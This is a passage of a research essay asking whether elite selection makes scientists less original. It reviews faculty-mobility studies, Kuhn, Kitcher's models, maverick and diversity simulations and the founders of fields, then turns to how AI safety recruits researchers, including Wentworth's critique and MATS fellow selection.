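We can test whether prestigious departments make people conventional by following scientists who move. Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, tracked 11,535 American professors who changed universities between 2011 and 2020. About 35 percent moved to a more prestigious tier of universities and 20 percent to a less prestigious one. The novelty of their work and its average disruption score changed little after the move, though the share of papers with a positive disruption score rose slightly. These results combine all the movers, so losses among those who moved up could have cancelled out gains among those who moved down.

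These studies provide little evidence that scientists at elite institutions are either less or more original than other scientists. None of the studies compares scientists by where they took their first degree, as a critic of undergraduate admissions would need.

### Better scientists or better jobs?

Scientists at elite institutions clearly receive more citations. *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists* compares researchers in six scientific and technical fields over the first 15 years of their careers. On average, those at elite institutions published 21.8 papers and received 494 citations, while the rest published 20.1 papers and received 305 citations, a difference of about 50 percent in citations per paper. Scientists at elite institutions may be more able, they may have better resources, or other scientists may pay more attention to the same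 idea when it comes from a famous institution.

In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (2019), Way, Morgan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of training from those of the workplace. They studied 2,453 professors at all 205 doctorate-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada. They first compared pairs who worked at similarly prestigious departments but had trained at departments that differed in prestige. In 359 such pairs, the person with the more prestigious doctorate did not publish more in the first five years of the job. In the 129 pairs used to compare citations, that person received 301 more citations on average.

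They then compared 194 pairs of computer scientists with similarly prestigious doctorates and similar publication records before they became professors. The one hired by the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers over the next five years. In a parallel comparison, the one at the more prestigious department also received an average of 344 more citations, although the median advantage was only 112. Computer scientists' output therefore depended more on where they worked than on where they had trained.

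Way and colleagues found little sign that prestigious departments had spotted talent that publication records missed. A department ten places higher in the ranking hired people who had published only 0.28 more papers in the previous five years. Prestigious departments also didn't get rid of unproductive people more often, since professors left at similar rates everywhere. More productive departments did tend to have more doctoral students per professor.

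The comparison of people with different doctorates includes only professors, so Berkson's paradox may distort it. A graduate of an obscure programme who gets a job alongside MIT graduates probably had to be exceptional, so a prestigious doctorate may be more informative about a randomly chosen graduate than these results suggest.

*Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) summarises another study that supports the resources explanation. The study matched 778 mid-career professors in pairs. In each pair, one professor moved somewhere with more funded graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and the other moved somewhere with fewer. The extra labour largely explained why people at prestigious universities publish more.

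Yan and Ni, however, found no lasting gain in papers or citations when professors moved to more prestigious universities. Their main method projects each professor's earlier trend forward, which could hide a benefit for young professors, whose output can't keep rising at the same speed. But they also compared movers with similar professors who stayed, and again found almost no difference. Perhaps a first job matters more than later ones because a new professor has no research group and needs the department's students, while an established one brings grants and collaborators.

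Comparing colleagues in the same department can also mislead. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that professors who trained abroad write more papers that are among the 1 percent most cited. That lead shrinks by 96 percent when we compare them with people in the same university, field, rank and year. But colleagues have all satisfied the same hiring committee, so the comparison removes differences in ability as well as resources. The smaller lead therefore doesn't show that the university produces the successful papers.

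### The same idea from a less famous place

The attention explanation has some direct support. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* cites evidence that authors from prestigious institutions do better when reviewers can see their names than when they can't, so some of their advantage must come from reviewers knowing who they are.

*Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) models how research topics spread as departments hire new professors. In the model, an idea that starts at a less prestigious university has to be much better to spread as far, because prestigious universities train so many of the professors whom other departments hire. In practice, hiring significantly drove the spread of topics such as quantum computing and topic modelling, but not of deep learning.

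*The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) looked at whose new ideas other researchers take up. It analysed about 1.2 million American doctoral theses and counted the pairs of concepts that each thesis was the first to connect. Lilian Bruch, for example, was the first to link "HIV" with "monkeys" in a thesis. The median student introduced four new links, a fifth of students introduced none, and about half of the new links never appeared in a later thesis.

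Women and non-white students introduced more new links than men and white students, but later theses took up their links less often. Prejudice may not explain all of this, because women's links tended to join more distant concepts, and other researchers were less likely to use distant links whoever made them. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026) argues that counting new concept pairs mixes two kinds of novelty, and that journals particularly undervalue women's work when it crosses fields.

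Hofstra and colleagues compared students at the same university, so their results don't show whether elite universities have more original students. They found that one idea can be taken up more than another that is equally new, which makes uptake a poor measure of originality. Students who introduced more new links were also more likely to become professors, which would be surprising if universities preferred conformists, as critics of academic selection claim. The career benefit was smaller for women in fields with mostly male students and for others in a minority in their discipline.

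We are fairly confident that resources and attention both contribute to the elite advantage. Computer scientists produce more when their first job is at a well-resourced department, and reviewers treat papers differently when they can see a prestigious name. The contribution of ability is much harder to estimate, because universities hire people partly for the qualities that later make them successful.

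*Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* shows that when jobs are scarce, a small difference in average ability between universities can produce a large difference in how likely their students are to be hired. If a professorship requires ability three standard deviations above one university's average, students at a university whose average is 0.6 standard deviations higher are about six times as likely to qualify.

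### Simonton's curve

People who think that education stifles originality often cite the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton. In *Select Publication Abstracts*, he summarises his 1976 analysis of data on historical figures that Catharine Cox had collected for Terman's research on genius. The sample included Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Beethoven, and eminence meant how much space reference works gave each person. Among creators, eminence rose with formal education up to a point and then fell, while among leaders it fell throughout. *How much education did the greatest creative geniuses of all time need?* (2012), which quotes a popular book, puts the creators' peak at about the level of a college dropout.

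The curve is weak evidence about scientists today. The people in the sample were born between 1450 and 1850, when painters and composers rarely needed a university education and the modern research doctorate hardly existed. They were all famous, so the curve cannot show whether more education would have made an ordinary person less likely to do original work. It also measures years of education rather than how selective the school was.

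Results from these data have changed before. In the same 1976 analysis, Simonton concluded that the link Cox had found between intelligence and eminence was an artefact of unreliable data and of the periods from which she drew her cases. Simonton and Song (2009), in *Eminence, IQ, physical and mental health, and achievement domain*, used further data on 282 of Cox's subjects and found that eminence did rise with IQ.

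*Turing Award elites revisited* (2021) covers 72 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Of these, 83 percent had a doctorate, 10 percent had stopped at a master's degree and 7 percent at a bachelor's. That doesn't prove that a doctorate makes people original, because award committees may overlook people outside universities. But if long study usually destroyed originality, the field's best ideas would have come mostly from the few who avoided it.

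### Where laureates studied

The best-known ranking of undergraduate institutions by Nobel Prizes comes from the psychologist Jonathan Wai and the physicist Stephen Hsu. Nature's *Where Nobel winners get their start* (2016) reported their finding that students at small, elite institutions have the best chance of winning one. According to *Nobel Laureates? École Normale Supérieure*, the French school came first, followed by Caltech, Harvard, Swarthmore and Cambridge.

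The ranking is by laureates per undergraduate, which favours small colleges and makes their positions unstable. Swarthmore College's *Swarthmore Among Top Schools for Producing Nobel Prize Winners* explains that the college came fourth with only five laureates, or about one for every 3,700 undergraduates. With two fewer laureates, its rate would have been 40 percent lower. The analysis included only institutions with at least three laureates, so a small college with one or two could not appear.

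The ranking counts against the idea that elite institutions have always kept out original people, but it is weaker evidence about the admissions system that Deresiewicz describes. Swarthmore's five laureates graduated between 1937 and 1968, when competition for places was far less intense. The École Normale Supérieure, like other grandes écoles, chooses most of its students by competitive examination, so extracurricular activities don't explain its success.

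Counting laureates instead of calculating a rate favours larger universities. *What Kind of Person Wins the Turing Award?* (2021) ranks the University of California at Berkeley, a large public university, first for both the undergraduate and graduate degrees of winners. Stanford had employed 22 of the winners, more than any other university, but only two had been undergraduates there and six graduate students. Anyone who looked only at where the winners worked would greatly overestimate how many Stanford had educated.

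### Doctoral training is a different filter

Doctoral training seems to be even more concentrated than undergraduate education. According to *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, about a fifth of American universities trained 80 percent of the professors with American doctorates. In economics, *Rise of the Kniesians* (2020) ranks universities by where Nobel laureates earned their doctorates and, with less weight, where the laureates' professors earned theirs. Harvard ranks first, followed by Chicago and MIT.

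Laureates also tend to have studied under other laureates. *The Nobel Family* (2023) traced who had taught whom and found that all but 31 of 727 laureates belonged to a single academic family tree. But a tree that goes back many generations will also connect many scientists who never won anything. It is more telling that only 66 laureates had no laureate among their academic ancestors or fellow students. This may be because good supervisors teach people to choose better problems, but they can also choose better students, and previous laureates can nominate candidates for the prize.

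This concentration isn't good evidence about undergraduate admissions, because doctoral programmes select differently. Professors in the subject usually choose the students. They look mainly for signs that an applicant can do research, such as a thesis, a published paper or a letter from another scientist, and having been class president hardly helps. This process may favour a different kind of conformity, since an applicant needs a professor who thinks her ideas are worth supervising, but Deresiewicz's complaint about teenagers with a dozen activities doesn't apply to it. Someone with a doctorate from Berkeley or Stanford may also have taken a first degree almost anywhere.

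## Does a field without a settled method need unconventional people?

Professors can look for signs of research ability in doctoral applicants because people in their subject broadly agree on what good research looks like. People in a preparadigmatic field don't have that agreement, and critics of elite recruitment conclude that such a field needs people who ignore convention. Thomas Kuhn, whose account of science gave us the idea of a paradigm, thought this kind of argument was at best half right.

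### Kuhn among the psychologists

In 1959 Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, spoke at a University of Utah conference on how to identify scientific talent. The psychologists there stressed divergent thinking. This was already a familiar view, as the philosopher Vasso Kindi explains in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*. In 1950 the psychologist J. P. Guilford had complained that mass education encouraged conformity and held back creative people, much as Deresiewicz did almost sixty years later. Kuhn argued that scientists need convergent thinking just as much. He called his talk "The Essential Tension", after the pull between the two.

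Kuhn's argument starts with how scientists learn. Students of physics or chemistry spend years on textbook problems with known answers, and they seldom read original papers or study rival theories. He agreed that this education was narrow. But scientists in these fields also repeatedly overturn their own theories. He didn't think this was a coincidence, because people notice that something has gone wrong only if they know precisely what to expect.

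In the nineteenth century, for example, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifted by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. They could detect this discrepancy only because they had spent decades on careful, conventional calculations. The discrepancy later became some of the first evidence for Einstein's theory of gravity.

Following the rules can also produce strange ideas. In *The Art of Research*, Aviña, Schunn and colleagues (2018) give the example of Paul Dirac, who arrived at the idea of antiparticles by taking an equation for the electron to its logical conclusion. They also suggest that people who quickly reject bad ideas have more time to think of new ones. Their chapter grew out of a meeting between physical scientists and people who study research, and they present these ideas as hypotheses to test.

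Kuhn wanted a scientist to be both "a traditionalist and an iconoclast". In a footnote he added that, strictly speaking, the scientific community as a whole must be both, and that some members will lean further one way than others. Recruiters can therefore aim for a mixture of people and needn't look for both qualities in every hire.

### Optics before Newton

Kuhn used the study of light before Isaac Newton to show what happens without convergence. From antiquity until the late seventeenth century, no theory of light was generally accepted. Some people thought that objects gave off particles, others that light was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that the eye sent something out. A newcomer met several competing schools, each with good evidence, and had to weigh them and choose. Kuhn granted that this was a better way to produce open-minded, flexible people,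 but he thought that optics had made very little progress in that period.

One reason is that, before Newton, every writer on optics had to start again from the foundations. Writers could choose which observations to explain, and they spent much of their effort answering other schools. After Newton, most researchers accepted that light consisted of particles, so they could take the basics for granted and work on the details.

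Kuhn judged the earlier period rather harshly. Before Newton was born, Johannes Kepler had worked out how the eye forms an image on the retina, and Willebrord Snell and René Descartes had found the law of how light bends when it enters water or glass. Consensus also had drawbacks. When Thomas Young argued at the start of the nineteenth century that light was a wave, people loyal to Newton responded with hostility. It is also hard to tell whether agreement produced progress in optics or whether Newton's successes produced the agreement.

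Even so, the example counts against the view that a young field mainly lacks unconventional people. For two thousand years, optics had bold and incompatible proposals, but no piece of work good enough to win over the rival schools and no researchers prepared to drop their own starting points and build on somebody else's. Kindi writes that without an established practice we would have only "diverse, mutually irrelevant speculations".

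Kuhn's advice to absorb a tradition before breaking with it can't apply directly to a field that has no tradition yet. Such a field needs new proposals, because none of the existing ones has convinced everybody. But it also needs people who will adopt a good proposal, and conformists may be better at that than mavericks. If conformists adopt proposals too eagerly, though, the field could settle on the first plausible idea. Philosophers have tried to work out the right balance of mavericks and conformists using mathematical models and simulations.

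### Spreading people between approaches

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that scientists can divide their work badly even when each of them chooses sensibly. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by taking X-ray photographs or by building models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work. But if every chemist therefore chooses X-rays, nobody builds models, even though the first few model builders could add a lot and the hundredth person taking X-rays adds almost nothing.

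In the simplest version, the probability that *n* people succeed with a method is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which allows us to add their probabilities. Suppose that there are 100 chemists, that *p* is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and that *k* is 0.05 for both. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, the community's chance of success is about 60 percent. If 57 use X-rays and 43 build models, which is the best split, it is 83 percent.

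Kitcher then replaced these high-minded chemists with careerists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. They change methods until nobody can improve their chances by switching. In this example, 72 end up using X-rays and 28 building models, and the community's chance of success is 81 percent, which is nearly the best possible. The careerists divide between the methods because each wants the best chance of the prize, even though none of them has an unusual mind or enjoys defying opinion.

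Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses related reasoning to explain why scientists reward only the first person to make a discovery. He argues that this rule is especially good at spreading effort between research programmes when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little. *Novelty versus Replicability* objects that his defence assumes findings will hold up when others repeat the work, and that the rule discourages people from checking them.

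These results are a problem for critics of elite universities. Deresiewicz's students have spent their lives competing for prizes, and such people will explore unpopular approaches if the rewards favor it, without any change in character.

The careerists do less well when a method needs a critical mass of people, a case Kitcher also considers. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential and the first few achieve very little. If all 100 chemists are using X-rays, one who leaves to build models reduces her chance of the prize from 0.6 percent to 0.1 percent. So nobody leaves, even though moving 30 people would raise the community's chance of success from 60 to 90 percent. With these numbers, leaving improves each person's chance of the prize only if at least eight go together. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head, who can take a group of students along. A lone maverick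 might leave anyway, but she would probably fail unless she could persuade others to join her.

Kitcher's model assumes that scientists know roughly how promising each method is and that everyone can recognise a correct answer. A preparadigmatic field is unlikely to satisfy either assumption. If people disagree about what would count as success, they can't award the prize for being right, and they may award it for impressing colleagues instead. Careerists would then crowd into whatever their colleagues already admire, as the Harvard students did when banks and consulting firms came to recruit.

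In such conditions, it helps to have some people who don't mind being unfashionable. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept working on the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Du Toit turned out to be right about drift. But Kitcher thinks it was also good that the chemist Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, after nearly everyone else had given up on it. A community can have a few people like Priestley in case the majority is wrong, though it would get nowhere if all its chemists were like him.

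Funders can also create variety on purpose. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that how scientists divide their work depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand. A foundation that pays for three competing approaches will get work on all three, even if the people it hires would all have chosen the same one.

### Mavericks and followers

Kitcher's chemists choose between two methods that they already know about. In a new field, researchers also have to discover which approaches are worth trying. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated this as a search across a landscape. They arranged 10,201 possible approaches to a topic on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. Most of the grid is a flat plain of worthless approaches, but it has two hills, and the height of each square represents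 the importance of what that approach would reveal. The simulated scientists start on the plain and can't see the hills from a distance. They follow one of three rules:

- Controls ignore everyone else. They keep going when the ground rises, and they step back and try a random new direction when it falls.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own.
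- Mavericks choose neighbouring squares that nobody has visited, and step back when the ground falls.

Groups of ten mavericks found both summits 99 percent of the time, in an average of 80 steps. Groups of ten controls did so 95 percent of the time but took an average of 6,075 steps, and groups of ten followers never did. Mavericks also seemed to help followers. Adding ten mavericks to a community of 400 followers raised the share of the hills it explored from 17 to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon argued that unconventional research costs more, because mavericks can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment, and that the best community would therefore have many followers and a few mavericks.

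Much of this result came from programming errors, though it is close to what critics of elite recruitment would like to be true. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) examined the code. On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time when they should have been walking. Followers moved to visited squares that were as high as their own, not only to higher ones. On flat ground, a follower would therefore step onto a new square, step back to the visited square it had just left, and repeat this for the rest of the simulation.

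Alexander and colleagues corrected the errors and reran the simulation. They also added a "swarm", whose members watch where nearby scientists are going and swerve to avoid getting too close. The table gives the results for groups of 100, all of which found both summits.

| Rule | Average steps to find both summits | Share of the hills explored after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 52 | 23% |
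| Mavericks | 54 | 37% |
| Controls | 42 | 67% |
| Swarm | 41 | 86% |

The swarm's 86 percent isn't strictly comparable with the other results, because its members keep moving after they reach a summit while the others stop. Among the other three, where the comparison is fairer, mavericks still explore more of the hills than followers do but take just as long to find the summits. Mavericks also depend on other people's choices as much as followers do, since they have to know where everyone has been to avoid those places. In this simulation, the controls, who search independently, do better than mavericks on both measures.

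The corrected mavericks don't help the followers either. Without mavericks, 100 followers explored 23 percent of the hills. When Alexander and colleagues added 50 mavericks and counted the two groups separately, the followers explored only 21 percent. The community as a whole did better only because it had gained 50 people who were good at exploring.

A landscape with two smooth hills is also easy to search. Alexander and colleagues tried a harder one, in which an approach consists of up to 96 beliefs that a scientist either holds or rejects, and the value of each belief can depend on several others. They let scientists copy any change that had helped a colleague. When the dependencies followed no pattern, copying barely affected how good the scientists' approaches eventually became, since a belief that improves one approach may spoil another. When the dependencies were orderly, copying made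 progress much faster, and in one version it cut the average number of steps from 998 to 278. Researchers in a new field can't know in advance which situation they are in, so they can't know how much to copy one another.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, defends the intuition behind the original model using a different landscape, in which scientists who explore and scientists who follow do benefit from each other, though with a restriction. The value of mavericks therefore depends on details that modellers can reasonably choose differently, and none of these simulations is a sound basis for deciding how many unconventional people to hire.

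### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

The models so far compare ways of choosing what to work on. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied whom to put on a team. They found that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best individuals, which would be a reason not to recruit only top performers.

In Hong and Page's simulation, 2,000 points stand in a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest value. Each problem solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 20, used in a fixed order, so there are 6,840 possible solvers. A solver with the steps 12, 4 and 13 checks the point 12 places ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then checks 4 places ahead, and so on until none of its steps leads to a higher value. Ten solvers chosen at random did better as a group than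 the ten with the best individual results.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the experiment in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and got the same result. Her list of the ten best solvers suggests why. Three of them used the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders. All three get stuck at any point from which each of those steps leads downhill, so together they can get no further than one could alone. The random solvers had fewer steps in common, so when one got stuck, another could often continue.

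Thompson did not accept that this showed the benefits of diversity. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing each pair of solvers' steps in order and counting the differences. By that measure her random group scored 131 and the best group 120, out of a possible 135. If diversity caused the difference, groups with the maximum score should have done better still. But when she tested such groups, they all did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the power of randomness, which computer scientists had known about for decades.

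She was even less impressed by the theorem that Hong and Page offered alongside the simulation. Its assumptions guarantee that every solver sometimes gets stuck, but that another can always continue. So many solvers are then drawn from the pool that the random group almost certainly contains every type, while the "best" group consists of identical copies of the best solver. The random group is therefore bound to win, but employers don't have to choose between a varied group and identical copies of one applicant.

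*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) also replicated the work and found that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that we can't reliably use these models to tell when. Part of the difficulty is that the values are random, so the landscape has no pattern for an expert to understand. When neighbouring points have similar values, groups of the best performers do better.

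These criticisms leave intact the more modest point that ten people who get stuck in the same places are little more useful than one of them, however good each is. A team of physicists from the same three departments might gain more from a capable biologist than from another physicist with slightly better marks. But the biologist would help because she knows different things, and she may be a thoroughly conventional biologist.

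### What outsiders contribute

Studies of real scientists also suggest that bringing in people with different knowledge helps. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared areas of the life sciences where an eminent researcher had died while still active with similar areas where the eminent researcher had lived. After a death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while scientists who had never worked with the researcher published more. The newcomers' papers drew on a different body of earlier work, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

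This is good evidence that a dominant group can keep useful people out. The newcomers probably wouldn't have arrived anyway, because they didn't arrive in similar areas where the star survived. But they were outsiders only to one small area. They were professional life scientists who had worked on something else, and many no doubt had excellent degrees and conventional careers. The life sciences also have settled methods, so newcomers could use skills they already had. A newcomer to a field without settled methods may find that nobody can tell her which of her skills apply.

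Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied a different kind of outsider in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010). Companies posted scientific problems on a website, and anyone could submit a solution for a prize. The judges didn't know who had sent in each entry. People were more likely to win if their expertise was further from the field of the problem, and women, who were more often on the margins of the scientific establishment, did better than men.

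Selection probably explains some of the advantage that people from distant fields have. Companies tend to post problems their own specialists haven't solved, so most of the problems that a specialist's usual methods can solve are never posted. People from distant fields are also likely to enter only when they recognise something they know how to do. If companies had posted all their problems, including the routine ones, specialists might well have won more often.

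The problems on the website also came with the hardest part of the work in a preparadigmatic field already done. Somebody had decided what the problem was, described it clearly and set the conditions a solution had to meet. Outsiders are evidently good at solving leftover problems of this sort. To find out whether they are equally good at deciding what the problems should be, we have to look at the people who started new fields.

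### Who founds a field?

Some people in AI safety think that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields, because older researchers have absorbed the existing ideas and have more to lose. Others reply that established researchers founded cryptography, the theory of computation, game theory and several similar fields.

The history of these fields partly supports both sides. In 1936, Alonzo Church, a professor at Princeton, and Alan Turing, who was in his early twenties and working at Cambridge, independently and precisely defined what it means to compute something. The main founders of game theory were John von Neumann, already one of the most famous mathematicians in the world, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

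Modern academic cryptography had a more mixed beginning. Claude Shannon gave the subject a mathematical foundation in the 1940s while working at Bell Labs, but it became an active university field only in the 1970s, with the invention of public-key cryptography. This lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Among its inventors, Martin Hellman was a Stanford professor, his collaborator Whitfield Diffie had no established academic position, and Ralph Merkle began working on the problem as an undergraduate project.

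The closest case to a controlled comparison is algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Three people reached its central ideas independently in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff worked largely outside the universities, Andrey Kolmogorov was a leading Soviet mathematician, and Gregory Chaitin was barely out of school. Since all three succeeded, neither high status nor the lack of it was essential.

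AI safety began further from the establishment. Vernor Vinge, a professor of computer science who also wrote science fiction, warned in a 1993 essay that machines might soon exceed human intelligence, but he didn't build a research field. The people who began to do so around 2000 included Nick Bostrom, who had become interested in the subject as a doctoral student and later founded a research institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer in his early twenties whom a recruiter visiting only universities would have missed because he had never been to college.

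Most of the other young founders had studied at highly selective universities. Turing, like Newton, graduated from Cambridge, Diffie graduated from MIT, and Merkle studied at Berkeley and then Stanford. They may have been outsiders to a subject or to its senior ranks, but a recruiter at an elite university could have met them. Chaitin is an exception, since he attended the City College of New York, which was public and free. The elite universities also chose students differently then, so we can't infer from these examples that today's admissions officers would have admitted the same people.

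Lists of founders are also weak evidence because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. If a thousand outsiders and fifty professors each tried to start a new field, and five from each group succeeded, the list would show equal numbers of outsiders and professors, even though a professor was twenty times as likely to succeed. Nobody has counted the failures, so we can't say which group a recruiter should prefer.

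Very few people do the work of founding a field. After Church and Turing defined computation, thousands of researchers spent decades proving theorems about it. Proving some of those theorems took great originality, but the researchers could start from a definition that their colleagues already accepted.

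## Is AI safety recruiting the wrong people?

AI safety already has its founders, and most people who join now work on problems that someone else posed. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the researcher John Wentworth argues that these are mostly the wrong problems. He had hoped that alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would settle on a paradigm and then progress much faster. He thinks it has begun to settle, but on easy problems, while the problems most likely to determine whether humanity survives get little attention. He compares researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because the light is better there.

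Wentworth leaves the defence of this diagnosis to other essays. He focuses on how the field got into this state, and blames much of it on recruitment.

### How easy problems win

Wentworth describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check its answers. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, but it is hard to measure whether they have made a catastrophe less likely.

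This kind of selection can have a large effect. Suppose 100 people join the field, and 50 choose a hard problem and 50 an easy one. After a year, 10 percent of the people on the hard problem and 80 percent of those on the easy one have results, and funders renew grants only for people with results. That leaves 5 people on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. Bolder recruits would only partly offset this. If 80 of the 100 had chosen the hard problem, 8 of them would remain, alongside 16 on the easy one.

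Funders who pay for visible output would get much the same result even if none of the people they fund were conformists.

Wentworth also has a psychological explanation, which is closer to Deresiewicz's account of the fear of failure. Another imaginary researcher, Carol, reaches the core of a hard problem, sees no way to start, and turns back within seconds to something easier. She then finds a reason the easier work is useful, or doesn't look for one because her friends already treat it as useful. People who have rarely failed might well be quick to turn back. But Wentworth admits he is speculating about what goes on in other people's heads, and he doesn't claim that people like Carol come from any particular kind of university.

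### Sheep and physicists

As Wentworth understands it, most newcomers to AI safety have come through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He describes the clubs' members as "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools", and thinks they lack the skill to find a way into the hardest problems. He thinks that takes roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc, a researcher who already has a doctorate. He doesn't consider the doctorate itself necessary, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. But he has tried training people and concluded that there is no substitute for years of technical study.

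Wentworth's complaint is nearly the opposite of the "excellent sheep" complaint. Deresiewicz thinks elite universities admit too many people who have excelled at everything they were set, while Wentworth thinks AI safety takes too many who haven't excelled enough. Wentworth would recruit physics postdocs, who have usually spent a decade passing exams and satisfying supervisors. Following his advice might mean recruiting at MIT more often, but in the physics department instead of the student clubs. If he is right that recruits come from ordinary universities, the field's problem can't be too many elite graduates. However, he gives no figures on where recruits studied, and AI safety groups do recruit at elite universities.

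The two critics do agree that people who are paid or praised for visible achievements will avoid questions with no obvious way to start.

In his 2022 essay AGI Ruin, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already raised a doubt that applies to Wentworth's remedy. He argued that hiring recognised geniuses from other fields would probably not produce great alignment work. Such people made their names in fields where they could quickly tell good results from bad, and they may do worse where they can't. They also chose fields where others would notice their talent, even if humanity needed them more elsewhere. Prize-winning students have the same weakness, though a theoretical physicist may have worked for years without an experiment to test her ideas.

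Yudkowsky wanted people who could have worked out the main difficulties of alignment without reading his list. That is a demanding test of originality, but it assumes the list is right. Someone who thought independently and arrived at a different list would presumably fail.

### Is it wrong to choose a problem you can solve?

Wentworth published his post on LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about alignment. In a later review there, one reader replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for tractable problems. Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a hard problem worth 100 units of safety, and a 1 in 2 chance of solving an easier problem worth one unit. She would contribute 0.1 units on average by working on the hard problem and 0.5 by working on the easier one, so she should choose the easier one.

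The calculation assumes that the easy result has value on its own. Wentworth thinks it often has none, because a method that works on today's systems will fail on much more capable ones unless somebody also solves the hard problem. So the dispute is mainly about how alignment works, and less about researchers' courage.

The history of AI partly supports the reviewer. Many researchers once dismissed simply making language models larger as unoriginal, yet today's systems depend heavily on it. But people who built larger models could test them right away. A safety researcher may have to wait for much more powerful systems to find out whether her method still works, and by then a mistake could do serious harm.

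The reviewer also thought Wentworth expected too much, citing researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. A second reviewer liked Wentworth's account of why people turn back from hard problems and agreed that the student clubs were an issue, but thought researchers with good judgment could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without confronting the whole problem of alignment directly.

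### Who gets into MATS?

The first reviewer said Wentworth was also wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, but gave no figures. MATS is a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced AI safety researchers, and it is one of the main ways into the field.

MATS selects its fellows competitively rather than simply taking whoever turned up at a student club. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of an unsigned evaluation of MATS's selection of fellows for summer 2026, reports about 2,200 applications and 120 offers. The admission rate was therefore about 5.5 percent, the same as Harvard's for applicants with no special connection. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives a range of 878 to 1,454 applications for each of the four previous rounds.

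So MATS is itself an elite selector, and its criteria matter as much as Harvard's. A language model first screened out the weakest applicants. For the empirical track, in which fellows run experiments, language models then scored the rest. Research skills counted for 50 percent of the score, technical execution for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. The 35 percent for technical execution included 7 points for mathematics and 17.5 for machine-learning engineering.

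The formula also multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.85 if her experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants had the same underlying scores, the one from a distant area would finish 20 percent lower. This rule would probably have hurt a physicist with no background in machine learning. It makes sense for mentors who need someone to start experiments in the first week, but it also makes the field less open to the people Wentworth wants. He could reasonably reply that the theory track, which had its own selection, would suit them better.

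*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that mentors who study the inner workings of AI models gave a lot of weight to mathematics and relevant research experience. Mentors working on control, which means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm, cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

Some applicants also took a test of research taste, the ability to judge which research is worth doing. Their results had almost no correlation (0.03) with the formula's score. All of them had already done well enough on other criteria to reach the last stage, which would weaken any link, but the formula seems to have measured something other than taste.

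MATS has also asked organisations what kinds of researcher they want. Its 2024 report distinguished "connectors", who link theory to experiments and open up new lines of work, from "iterators", who improve an existing line through rapid experiments, and "amplifiers", whose main strength is managing or communicating research. Organisations mostly wanted iterators and amplifiers. That fits Wentworth's complaint, but also the history of other fields, where a few people start a line of work and many more carry it out. Demand from employers can't show how many connectors the field needs, since an organisation built around one approach has little reason to hire someone who might replace that approach.

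### Conformity after recruitment

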